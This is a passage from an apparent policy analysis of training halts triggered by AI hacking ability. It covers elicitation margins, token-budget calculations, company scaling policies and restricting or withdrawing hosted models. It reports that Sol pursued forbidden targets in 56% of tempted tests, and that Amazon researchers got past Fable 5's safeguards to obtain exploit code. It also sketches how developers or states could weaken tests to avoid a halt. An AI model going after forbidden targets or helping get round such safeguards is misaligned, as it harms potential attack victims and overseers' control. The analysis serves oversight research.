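A third model, C, solves 52% because its developer spent months perfecting a scaffold for it. C triggers the halt, although B is more dangerous. If the rule relies on developers' own scores, a developer that wants to avoid a halt therefore has a reason to test its models in a mediocre scaffold.

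This is a serious problem for the trigger. It also limits what the halt can achieve, because the later the trigger fires, the more hidden ability is already in the world, and stopping training won't remove it.

### What engineers and chips would do during a halt

A training halt would stop some gains that look like improvements to an existing model. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview did much better than the first on AISI's cyber ranges, and AISI concluded that large jumps "do not always require new model releases". But the later version was a new checkpoint, which normally means that the developer had continued to train the model. A rule that covered only new releases would miss this kind of improvement.

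The other gains would continue, and a halt might speed them up. The chips that train models can also run them, so a developer with an idle training cluster could use it to offer longer runs or to automate the search for better scaffolds. Engineers who would have built the next model would have time to improve the current one.

A halt would also give people more time to work on each model. At present a new model arrives every few months, and work on drawing out the old one's abilities largely stops, so published elicitation gains reflect only a short period of work. If the same generation of models stayed in use for three years, the total gain could be larger than any measured so far.

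Some proposals would deliberately push resources in this direction. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest preparing thresholds for automated AI research. If a threshold is passed, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal is not about hacking. But spreading existing AI faster means building better agents around it, and a scaffold that helps an agent finish a long office task might also help it carry out an intrusion.

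The shift may not make much difference to hacking. A typical successful run on Zero Energy costs $168, so attackers are not short of chips, and a larger supply would help them less than it would help, say, a company serving millions of customers. Most of the engineers would presumably work on commercial products. Where scaffolds matter less for stronger models, as in bug repair, the extra labour would also bring diminishing returns.

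Existing models can probably do part of the scaffold work themselves. In the Princeton experiment, a small model proposed better versions of its own working loop, and on Zero Energy the Astra models built tools mid-run. This makes improvement during a halt less dependent on skilled people. It also means AISI's result already includes some of the gain, since a model that makes its own tools has less need for tools made by others.

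It is unknown whether this could become a cycle in which each better scaffold helps the model design the next one. The weights would presumably limit it. In the study of agents that train other models, the agents made most of their gains early and then kept refining their first idea. Without a halt, developers usually get past this kind of limit by switching to a stronger model.

### Whether a late crossing does as much harm

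An attack that destroys a hospital's records does the same harm no matter when the attacker's model finished training. A late crossing could be worse than an early one. OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced hacking features because it rated the model Critical before release. A model rated High is distributed more widely with fewer restrictions, so if it crosses the threshold a year later, many more people will already have access to it. Withdrawing it might be difficult, or impossible if its weights are open.

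The number of such models is growing. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh, quoted in Help Net Security, expects that open models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's will probably appear during 2027. A halt would delay this if it covered the developers of open-weight models. Otherwise, it would mainly give them time to catch up.

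On the other hand, a new model can exceed the threshold by a wide margin, while a fixed model usually passes it gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every completed run. If a fixed model reaches the threshold only with the best scaffold and a very large budget, fewer people can use it dangerously than a new model that gets there in an ordinary setup. The new model also has its own elicitation gap, so people will find ways to get even more out of it.

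New models can also make a given attack cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for about 40% of what GPT-6 Astra cost and in a little over a third of the time. Scaffolds can lower costs too. Once someone publishes a good one, anybody can copy it, so the difference in who can use the ability may not last long.

The harm from either kind of crossing also depends on the state of defences at the time. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's Annual Review for 2026, which covers 337 incidents. Most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC saw no real attack in which AI enabled a new class of attack. The review does not cover what Astra-level models might do with fewer restrictions. But it suggests that a crossing in 2028 could do much less damage than one in 2026, if defenders used the two years to fix those weaknesses. So this premise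 holds for a late crossing just after the halt begins, and gets weaker the longer the crossing takes.

### What a halt can do without preventing the crossing

The last premise has some force if a halt has only one stated aim. If a government asked its companies to give up years of progress so that no model would reach the Critical level, and an old model then reached it, the government would have broken its promise. OpenAI defines that level by harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and someone might reasonably say that further gains in ability hardly matter after that, because the catastrophe is already possible.

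But a halt also limits how far beyond the line anyone gets. Let a be the best model's hacking ability when the halt begins. After t months of halt, elicitation has added e(t). Without the halt, new models would have added g(t) over the same months and elicitation would have added e′(t). Ability is then a + e(t) with the halt and a + g(t) + e′(t) without it, so the halt lowers it by

g(t) + e′(t) − e(t)

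The halt makes no difference only if it speeds up elicitation enough to replace everything new models would have added. Simply adding the gains is crude, but it probably understates the halt's effect, because newer models gain more from extra tokens, which makes e′(t) larger than it would be for the old model.

Infobae reports that all three Zero Energy models came out between July and November 2026, and a training halt in July would have achieved much more than one in September. If every developer had stopped training in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the model in question, then on AISI's evidence nobody would have solved the range in November unless someone had found a much better way to run that model. By 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, GPT-6 Astra already existed and could solve the range. A halt then would only have kept the attack slower and more expensive than GPT-6.2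 Astra made it, though it might also have prevented later models that can do things AISI has not yet tested.

A halt also gives defenders time, and that time may be worth more than the same number of months without a halt. A given model in a given scaffold can find only so many flaws in a piece of software, and while models stay the same, defenders can use that model to find and patch them. Every stronger model lets both attackers and defenders find more flaws. Better elicitation does the same on a smaller scale, so defenders would never quite finish during a halt, but they would have a better chance of keeping up. In the UK, two government pilot schemes have already used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

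The weakness of this reply is that many organisations do not use the time they have. According to the NCSC's review, the threat has grown faster than the UK's defences, and organisations have too often put off spending on security. Even some attacks linked to foreign states succeeded because nobody had applied an available patch in time. After Zero Energy, Haigh's advice was to fix flaws within hours, protect administrator accounts and take old systems offline if nobody can maintain them. He acknowledged that none of it was new. The NCSC also expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from AI in defence, while those with old technology fall further behind.

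A two-year halt might therefore help banks and large software companies a lot and a small hospital trust very little. Funding for patching, and rules that require it, would make the halt more useful. Without them, the stronger reason for a halt is that it keeps attackers from getting much better models.

### A state that stockpiles models just under the line

Suppose several states agree to stop training when any model scores 50% on an agreed hacking test. One of them trains a series of models to 48% or 49% and stores them. It also builds private scaffolds and collects records of its own intrusions. When a rival's model reaches 50%, everyone stops training, and the state secretly uses its scaffolds to raise its stored models' scores to 60%.

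Unlike weapons, models can be copied at almost no cost. A thousand copies of one model can attack more targets at once than a single copy can, but they are no more skilled. Different models add skill only if they fail at different tasks. Three models that each solve 49% of a test might together solve anywhere from 49% to 100% of it, or about 87% if their failures are independent. They may do better if one can continue from another's progress, as RAND has observed. A trigger that evaluates each model separately would not detect these effects.

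If the state left the agreement, it could also resume training its stored models from 49% and pass the line long before states that had stopped at 30% could.

A later crossing doesn't make the halt pointless. Without the halt, the state would have the same scaffolds and records, plus stronger models to use them with. The halt limits the stockpile to what models of that generation can do.

The damage comes before the halt, from the incentive the agreement creates. Since the halt freezes every state where it stands, each does best by being as close to the trigger as possible when the halt begins. States that would otherwise have trained at a moderate pace have a reason to hurry towards 49%, which could leave more models near the threshold than there would be without an agreement. Lowering the trigger to 35% would not remove that incentive, because states would then gather at 34%. But their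 models would start further below the danger level, so elicitation would have to add more capability for them to cross it.

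## Elicitation margins: setting the trigger below the threshold

If the danger level on a hacking test is 50% and a halt begins at 35%, the rule has a margin of 15 points. Whether that is enough depends on how much of a model's ability the testers missed and how much other people will add later. Anthropic set a numerical margin of this kind in 2023 but dropped it the following year because it thought the science of testing could not support a specific number.

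### What the margin has to cover

Let T be the cyber threshold, written as a score on an agreed test, and let R be the score at which the halt begins. The elicitation margin is

m = T − R

T is the score a model could get in the best conditions the rule has to guard against, such as a very good scaffold and a large token budget. R is the score testers get in a few days or weeks with their own scaffold and budget.

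The margin has two jobs. It has to cover ability that existing techniques could already bring out but the testers missed, perhaps because their scaffold suited the model badly. Call this u. It also has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Call the gain from those f(H), where H is the length of time for which the rule has to hold. The margin is wide enough if

m ≥ u + f(H)

For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and testers score a model at 35%. A better existing scaffold would have added eight points, and techniques invented over the next two years will add ten more, bringing the model to 53%. A trigger of 40% would miss this model. The two gains total 18 points, so the trigger must be no higher than 32%.

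Testers can shrink u with bigger budgets, more scaffolds and some further training of the model. Only a shorter H shrinks f(H), so this part of the margin depends on how soon somebody tests the model again or can withdraw it.

Training needs a separate allowance, because models improve between tests. On Irregular's set of ten long attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and its successor Astra 59%. With a threshold of 50% and a trigger of 35%, Sol's score would not have triggered a halt, and Astra's would have triggered one only when it was already nine points past the threshold. The company rules that contained numbers were designed mainly for this problem.

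### Early rules with numbers in them

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made commitments about when it would add safeguards or pause training. It designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it, aiming for a sixfold gap in "effective compute". Effective compute is roughly the computation that would have produced an equally good model if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

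A model just under the trigger at one test can grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 from the sixfold buffer. Anthropic wanted some room so that training could continue during the tests. But the remaining margin would not cover many post-training enhancements, since most of those that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a factor of five on particular benchmarks.

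Anthropic dealt with elicitation in a different part of the policy. It counted a model as dangerous if further techniques, including scaffolds, tools and prompts, could bring it to the dangerous level for less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $1 million, whereas the Princeton experiment improved a hacking agent for less than $36. The spending limit was therefore generous, but the rule covered only techniques that Anthropic knew of at the time, so it accounted for u but not f(H).

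Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale could pass the tests after all, it would stop taking new customers for that model and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the sixfold buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. It also wrote that more dangerous levels might need a more conservative buffer because elicitation techniques develop quickly.

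Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, also used a factor of six, but as the interval between tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised an "adequate safety buffer" but did not say how large it would be.

### What the later versions kept

Anthropic withdrew both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explains that specific methods may go out of date when new research appears, and that the science of evaluations is "not currently mature enough" to predict the precise buffer a model needs. Anthropic also lengthened the retesting interval from three months to six, because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones.

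Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a general requirement in place of the earlier numbers. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Under the policy, a technique was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large custom infrastructure. Testers had to use a model without its safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to leave a margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing. Anthropic admitted that these later effects were very hard to estimate.

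A comment in the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* illustrates the first of a margin's two uses, which is to allow for under-elicitation in testing. Anthropic had stated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A staff member who worked on the policy corrected this, writing that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for it not to matter. That defence is reasonable while models are weak, but the same shortfall would be serious in a model close to a threshold.

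The 2026 policy contains no numerical margin. Anthropic now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that the risk is low, and says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle the question. The policy's table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks, so there is no cyber threshold from which to set a margin.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach the cyber threshold before the next full assessment. Its testers try to give the model suitable scaffolds and enough computing time to represent the systems people will probably build with it. Google may lower the alert thresholds or test more often if progress shows that the buffer is too small.

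Google may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the danger level. This makes sense when a test turns out to be a poor guide to real ability. But in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, argue that evaluators should agree on thresholds while designing a test and not debate them once the results are in. Their advice seems essential for a halt between rivals, since a party that can move its own trigger has promised very little. Google's alerts do not start a halt in any case, and even a model that reaches the cyber level can be developed further if Google considers its weights secure enough.

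| Policy | Margin | When tests are due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 times effective compute | every 4 times effective compute, and every 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "adequate", no number | every 6 times effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2025 | headroom for widely accessible techniques, no number | after 4 times effective compute or 6 months of new techniques |
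| Google, 2026 | alert thresholds, no number | before a new model's first external release, and again after a material gain in ability |
| Anthropic, 2026 | none stated | risk reports every 3 to 6 months |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to stating both purposes of the margin. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for under-elicitation in the tests and for gains in ability after the assessment. They also agree to use up-to-date elicitation that matches what likely attackers could do. Each developer chooses the size of its own margin. One developer's safety framework, posted by METR (2025), contains similar promises of state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

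Wording like this is hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that better scaffolds can require new protections even when the model has not changed. They also note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of fines may give companies a reason to avoid numbers, since it is much easier to check whether a company kept a sixfold buffer than to prove that its buffer was not "adequate".

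### "Cannot rule out" as a margin

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Its trigger was the point at which its staff could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, so the size of the margin depended on how uncertain they were, and OpenAI gave no number for it. Anthropic had adopted the same principle in its 2025 policy, under which it would treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not make the case that the model was below it. It expected that it might do so for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

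A "cannot rule out" trigger reduces what a developer gains from poor testing. A weak test produces a low score, which lets the developer carry on under a numerical trigger, but under "cannot rule out" the same test leaves doubt, which starts the safeguards. This advantage disappears if the developer also decides when a doubt is serious, as OpenAI's leadership does. A developer that tests very little may see nothing to worry about.

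The principle also gives no fixed distance between the trigger and the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only 25 days after it first expressed the doubt, and nothing in its account suggests that Astra's hacking ability had grown much in between, so Astra was probably already Critical when the doubt arose. OpenAI still had time to prepare safeguards before the release, but a halt at that point would have been too late to prevent a Critical model from existing. A numerical trigger would have had to stop training earlier, when the model was weaker and nobody doubted that it was below Critical.

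### The 2024 experiment

METR, formerly ARC Evals, suggested that developers add a safety margin for later enhancements, which might come from the developer's own work before the next test or from outsiders who had stolen the weights. In 2024, it tried to size such a margin by measuring how much these enhancements had added to GPT-4's abilities.

The researchers put together 195 tasks in twelve groups, including repairing servers, writing small programs and answering difficult science questions. They allowed 500,000 tokens per task and had not used any of them to develop their agents. Only two tasks involved hacking, and both were very easy.

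The researchers first tested GPT-4 in a simple scaffold, before any fine-tuning. It succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's fine-tuned version of June 2023 succeeded on about 30% in the same scaffold. The researchers then rewrote prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to about 38%, an eight-point gain that was not statistically significant.

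OpenAI's fine-tuning improved performance by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in the researchers' best agent. A halt would stop such fine-tuning, but the size of the gain still matters when setting a trigger for a model in the middle of training. That model's scores may be far below what it will reach after fine-tuning, so its trigger has to be correspondingly lower.

The researchers tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once somebody has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. But they expected substantial room for improvement to remain, and they thought the eight points were probably an underestimate for several reasons. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and they left out some obvious techniques. Developers had also not tuned the model specifically for dangerous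 tasks, where easy improvements might remain. However, the researchers had chosen tasks of a difficulty that was likely to show differences between these agents, which may have made all the gains look larger. Two widely used open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than the researchers' own simple one, so a tester who uses a ready-made scaffold may need a wider margin than one who carefully builds a simple one.

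A margin of eight points would be much too small for a current model. The agents of 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI found that recent models are still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. Switching between two ordinary scaffolds also changed Claude Opus 5's score on command-line tasks by 27 points.

### A margin worked out from token budgets

A margin can be calculated for tokens, at least. In AISI's example, where a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling of the tokens adds about 5.4 percentage points. The example is an illustration, not a measurement of a particular model, so the results below are illustrations too. Its percentages happen to match the first two in the GPT-4 experiment.

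Suppose the threshold is a score of 30% with 50 million tokens. Testers who use only 2 million tokens have to set the trigger at 5%, because a model that scores 5% on that budget will reach 30% with 50 million. The margin is 25 points, or five-sixths of the threshold.

An attacker might use more than 50 million tokens. At 500 million tokens, another 3.3 doublings, the same model would reach about 48%. An attempt that used all 500 million would cost about $1,150 at the price AISI paid on Zero Energy. If the threshold is 30% at 500 million tokens, the triggers have to drop again.

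| Tokens per attempt in the test | Trigger if the threshold is 30% at 50 million tokens | Trigger if the threshold is 30% at 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | none possible |
| 10 million | 17.5% | none possible |
| 50 million | 30% | 12% |
| 100 million | | 17.5% |
| 500 million | | 30% |

"None possible" means the calculation gives a trigger below zero. A model could fail every task at 2 million tokens and still pass 30% at 500 million, so no score in the small test would be low enough to be safe. There is little reason to run such a small test, since AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average.

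These triggers account only for the gains from using more tokens. Better scaffolds or further training add to those gains, so the trigger needs to be below 30% even when the test uses the full token budget.

The calculation also assumes that the testers know how much a model's results improve with each doubling of tokens. A model that starts at 5% and gains three points per doubling would reach only 19% at 50 million tokens, so a trigger of 5% would halt its training unnecessarily. A model that starts at 4% and gains eight points per doubling would not set off the trigger but would reach 41%. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a margin based on last year's models will probably be too narrow.

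AISI's time horizons for real models give a similar margin. Going by the best recent models, if the threshold were a 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens, the trigger would have to be a horizon of about two hours in AISI's test with a 2.5-million-token cap. That ratio is partly extrapolated, but it is better grounded than the 5% and 30% figures.

### How much elicitation is enough

A tester can always try one more scaffold or one more week of fine-tuning, and the developers' policies set no agreed stopping point. Two testers can therefore report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

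Testers can reasonably stop raising the token budget once a larger one brings no new tasks within a model's reach. AISI is trying to define these "minimum informative budgets", but it may not find them soon for hacking tasks, because most models were still improving at the largest budgets tested. Its later analysis argues that testers should report a curve showing how the success rate changes with the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI is also looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs, since the most informative tests are expensive.

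The threshold can also suggest a minimum token budget for testing, because longer tasks need more tokens, even when AISI counts only the successful run that used the fewest on each task. By AISI's estimate, a threshold for week-long intrusions requires tests with billions of tokens, so a failure at 10 million is almost no evidence about whether a model has reached it. AISI warns that the figures vary a lot from task to task, and the minimum may fall as models become more efficient.

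Scaffolds and fine-tuning have no comparable scale, because nobody can list them in order and see where the gains level off. The usual alternative is to match the effort of a likely attacker, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. The resulting margin depends heavily on which attacker the testers have in mind, and one wide enough for a criminal group may be too narrow for an intelligence agency. In an agreement between states, each party has to assume that the others' agencies will use the models, so the testers would have to match an effort they can't observe.

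Google notes that other actors may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and that tests therefore have to be conservative. If testers can't match that effort, the trigger has to be set far enough below the threshold to allow for the difference.

A halt probably needs a fixed procedure, even an imperfect one. The parties could agree on the token budgets, the number of scaffolds, the length of fine-tuning and the people who do the work. That would make scores comparable, and experience with the procedure would show how much capability it usually misses. Gekker and colleagues add that experts reviewing the results should be able to agree whether a model has passed the threshold. They also recommend tests both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that testers can see when a model is getting close.

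### Whether a wide margin would stop everyone at once

A trigger far below the threshold will catch many models that are not dangerous. On Irregular's ten long attacks, a threshold of 50% with a 25-point margin would put the trigger at 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% and would have started the halt. Sol later failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, so OpenAI could fairly have complained that it had to stop over a model without the dangerous capability. If several developers had models at that level, they would all have had to stop.

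A halt triggered by Sol would have prevented Astra, though, which is the purpose of a halt at a cyber threshold. The jump between the two models was so large that any trigger Sol did not set off would have fired too late. People who object that the margin is too wide are often objecting to halting before the danger is visible, but any halt that works in time has to do that.

However, Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict test restricts useful models, and that people may then ignore it when a real risk appears. In 2023, Anthropic planned for this by saying that if its tests turned out to leave more than the intended sixfold buffer, it would write new ones before it resumed training.

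A series of triggers can reduce the burden of an elicitation margin. A low score could lead to more thorough tests, a higher one to smaller training steps, and only the highest to a halt. Parts of this approach already exist. Anthropic planned to begin with simple tests and run harder ones only if a model did well on them, and under its 2025 policy it could limit the next increase in training for a model just below a threshold. Google has lower "tracked" levels with lighter measures for some risks, though not for hacking. A series of triggers helps only if models improve in small enough steps to set them off one at a time.

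The other reply is to let developers earn a narrower margin by testing more thoroughly. In the calculation above, a developer that tests at 2 million tokens has to stop at 5%, while one that tests at 50 million can continue until 30%. This would reverse the present incentive, under which thorough testing leaves a developer less room to train.

### Techniques nobody has invented

The allowance for future techniques has no natural upper limit. Some past enhancements raised performance on particular benchmarks as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would have, and a future one could raise it more. A critic could therefore call any finite margin arbitrary.

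A margin only has to make a late crossing of the threshold unlikely for as long as the rule applies. Anthropic's 2025 wording, which set aside "surprising advances", left part of the risk uncovered on purpose, and engineers who design bridges or aircraft also leave some extreme cases uncovered. A developer should state what its margin assumes so that people can compare the assumption with what happens. Anthropic asked its testers to forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests. If those forecasts were public and usually too low, that would be a good reason to widen the margin.

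Past gains can only loosely inform the estimate. The scaffolds in the GPT-4 experiment roughly followed a year of one team's work, so the eight points are a crude estimate of what a small team added in a year. During a halt, many more engineers could spend several years on the same models. The figure also comes from general tasks, and no comparable series exists for hacking tests.

For open-weight models, the period H has no end because nobody can recall the weights, so estimates based on one or two years of progress don't justify any particular margin. Rules could still require a much lower score before a developer releases weights than before it continues training, because only the release is permanent.

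### Parties that gain by testing weakly

A developer that tests weakly to avoid a halt can defeat a wider margin by testing even more weakly. To prevent this, the margin would have to assume the weakest test anyone might run, and every honest party would then have to halt earlier than necessary.

Requiring developers to report how scores change with budget, instead of a single score, removes the easiest way to understate a model's ability, which is to stop testing early. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the rule could assume that they keep rising at the same rate up to the budget in the threshold. A developer that stopped early would then be judged on the extrapolated score, which will often be higher than the true one and so count against it. AISI also wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from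 a test that ended too soon. Curves don't solve the problem of poor scaffolds, though, because a poor scaffold can make scores level off early and the model look less capable than it is.

Outside elicitation teams can find better scaffolds than the developer's own, as Li and colleagues did for Astra and Claude Opus 5. They need good access. The researchers in the GPT-4 experiment thought they might have got substantially stronger results with access to the model's weights. The teams also need independence. Anthropic requires that the external reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, and it does not want reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI developers. But those reviewers comment on the company's reasoning, and the policy does not ask them to run their own tests, which a halt would require.

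Prize contests would widen the search further. An organiser could offer money to whoever gets the highest score out of a fixed model on private tasks. The closest existing practice is probably the bug bounty, in which companies, including Anthropic, pay outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. In a contest, nobody has to decide in advance how much elicitation is enough, because people continue as long as the prize is worth the effort. If the organiser repeated the contest each year with the same model, the increase in the winning score would directly measure f(H).

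The winning entry would also be a better attack tool than anything its author started with. The organiser would have to run entries on its own isolated machines, keep the code secret and choose contestants carefully, which would reduce the number of entrants. Some entrants would tune their scaffolds to the style of the tasks, and their scores would then overstate what the model can do elsewhere. A state with an unusually good scaffold would have no reason to enter, so the best score in the contest could be lower than the score that state could get.

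## What a halt would have to cover after a model is released

Even a carefully chosen margin can be too small, in which case a model already in use will cross the cyber threshold while training is halted. If the developer hosts the model, it can retest it, restrict access, monitor its use, or shut it down. The developer can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine, whether that person downloaded the weights legally or stole them.

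### Testing a hosted model again

Developers do most of their testing just before a release. During a halt, that prompt for testing would be gone, while engineers would probably be putting more effort into existing models. The halt's rules would therefore have to require tests at other times.

The simplest approach is to retest the model on a fixed schedule. The elicitation margin has to cover f(H), the gain from techniques that people invent during H, the period in which the rule has to hold. For a hosted model, H shrinks to the time until the next test plus the time it takes to act on the result. If new techniques add ten points over two years at a steady pace, testing every six months means the margin has to cover only about 2.5 points, plus a little for the delay in acting.

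Gains don't come steadily, though. A change of scaffold moved Claude Opus 5's score on command-line tasks by 27 points, and scheduled tests alone could miss a jump like that for months. The rules could also require a new test after events such as the publication of a scaffold that beats the testers' own, a steep fall in token prices, or a real attack in which the model did something it had failed to do in tests. Developers would have little reason to look for such events, so an outside body should be able to call for a test too.

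Repeating a test is cheap once it exists. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total. A fixed model can't memorise old tasks, but engineers can tune a scaffold to them, and an agent with web access can look up published solutions, so testers would need to keep the tasks private and replace some of them from time to time.

The developer of a hosted model can also learn from customers' requests, which testers don't see. Customers bring their own scaffolds, and every request passes through the developer's servers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Such records could also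 show that somebody has found a much better way to run the model, perhaps before any tester finds it.

### Restricting who can use it

If a new test shows that a hosted model has crossed the threshold, the developer can keep selling access to it but refuse dangerous hacking requests from most users. OpenAI has a system for this called Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, which checks the identity of people who do security work and relaxes the model's refusals for them. OpenAI later added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it had trained further for hacking tasks. In May it offered a successor in a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026).

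By August OpenAI had a separate service for defenders, Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. Only Red, the higher tier, included the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* (McCann, 2026). Astra's most advanced hacking features went to only a handful of partners at first, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI planned to widen access later through Blue. In November it also limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers.

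Everyone else gets a model that refuses most prohibited requests. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*, OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get past their safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited requests, so about one in twelve got through, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The figure for Sol matters more to a halt, because a model that crosses the threshold late would be a widely released one like Sol. Until OpenAI replaced them, its safeguards would be the ones the company thought adequate for a weaker model. The rules could require developers to have stronger safeguards ready for any model near the threshold, so that they are in place within days of a bad test result.

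Attackers can retry a refused request, but each attempt leaves a record under an account that the developer can close. Monitoring is therefore more useful against repeated attempts than refusals alone. It is less effective against an attacker who takes over a vetted customer's account or splits an operation into requests that look harmless.

Access limits also do nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety work on Astra aimed to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. In tests that tempted the models with forbidden targets, Sol went after them 56% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra kept to its task, according to The National CIO Review. A re-test during a halt should probably include such tests, since a longer-running scaffold gives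 a model more chances to stray from its task.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model completely. Anthropic did so in June 2026, though on government orders and for a reason unrelated to better elicitation.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

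The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. It also says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public record contains mainly the company's side.

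To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic says it sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". This is the same idea as an elicitation margin and has the same drawback, that a wider margin stops more harmless work.

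The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours. It also shows the problems caused by a lack of agreed criteria. Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow bypass, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did almost nothing to reduce the hacking ability available to people, because they could get the same help elsewhere.

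Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed scoring each bypass on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Under a halt, new scaffolds could be scored in the same way. A scaffold that adds a few points on capture-the-flag puzzles and needs an expert to run it might call for another test. If a freely available scaffold let beginners take over hardened networks, the developer would have to restrict the model at once.

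Withdrawing a model would be more disruptive during a halt than it was in June, because no stronger model would be on its way to replace it. The developer could reduce the disruption by moving users to an older model. Anthropic already does this with individual requests, sending those that Fable 5's classifier blocks to Opus 4.8.

### Open weights and stolen weights

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model. It can monitor and limit use, cut off users, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. It loses all of these abilities over any downloaded copy. Deleting the original files from a website does not remove the copies people have already made.

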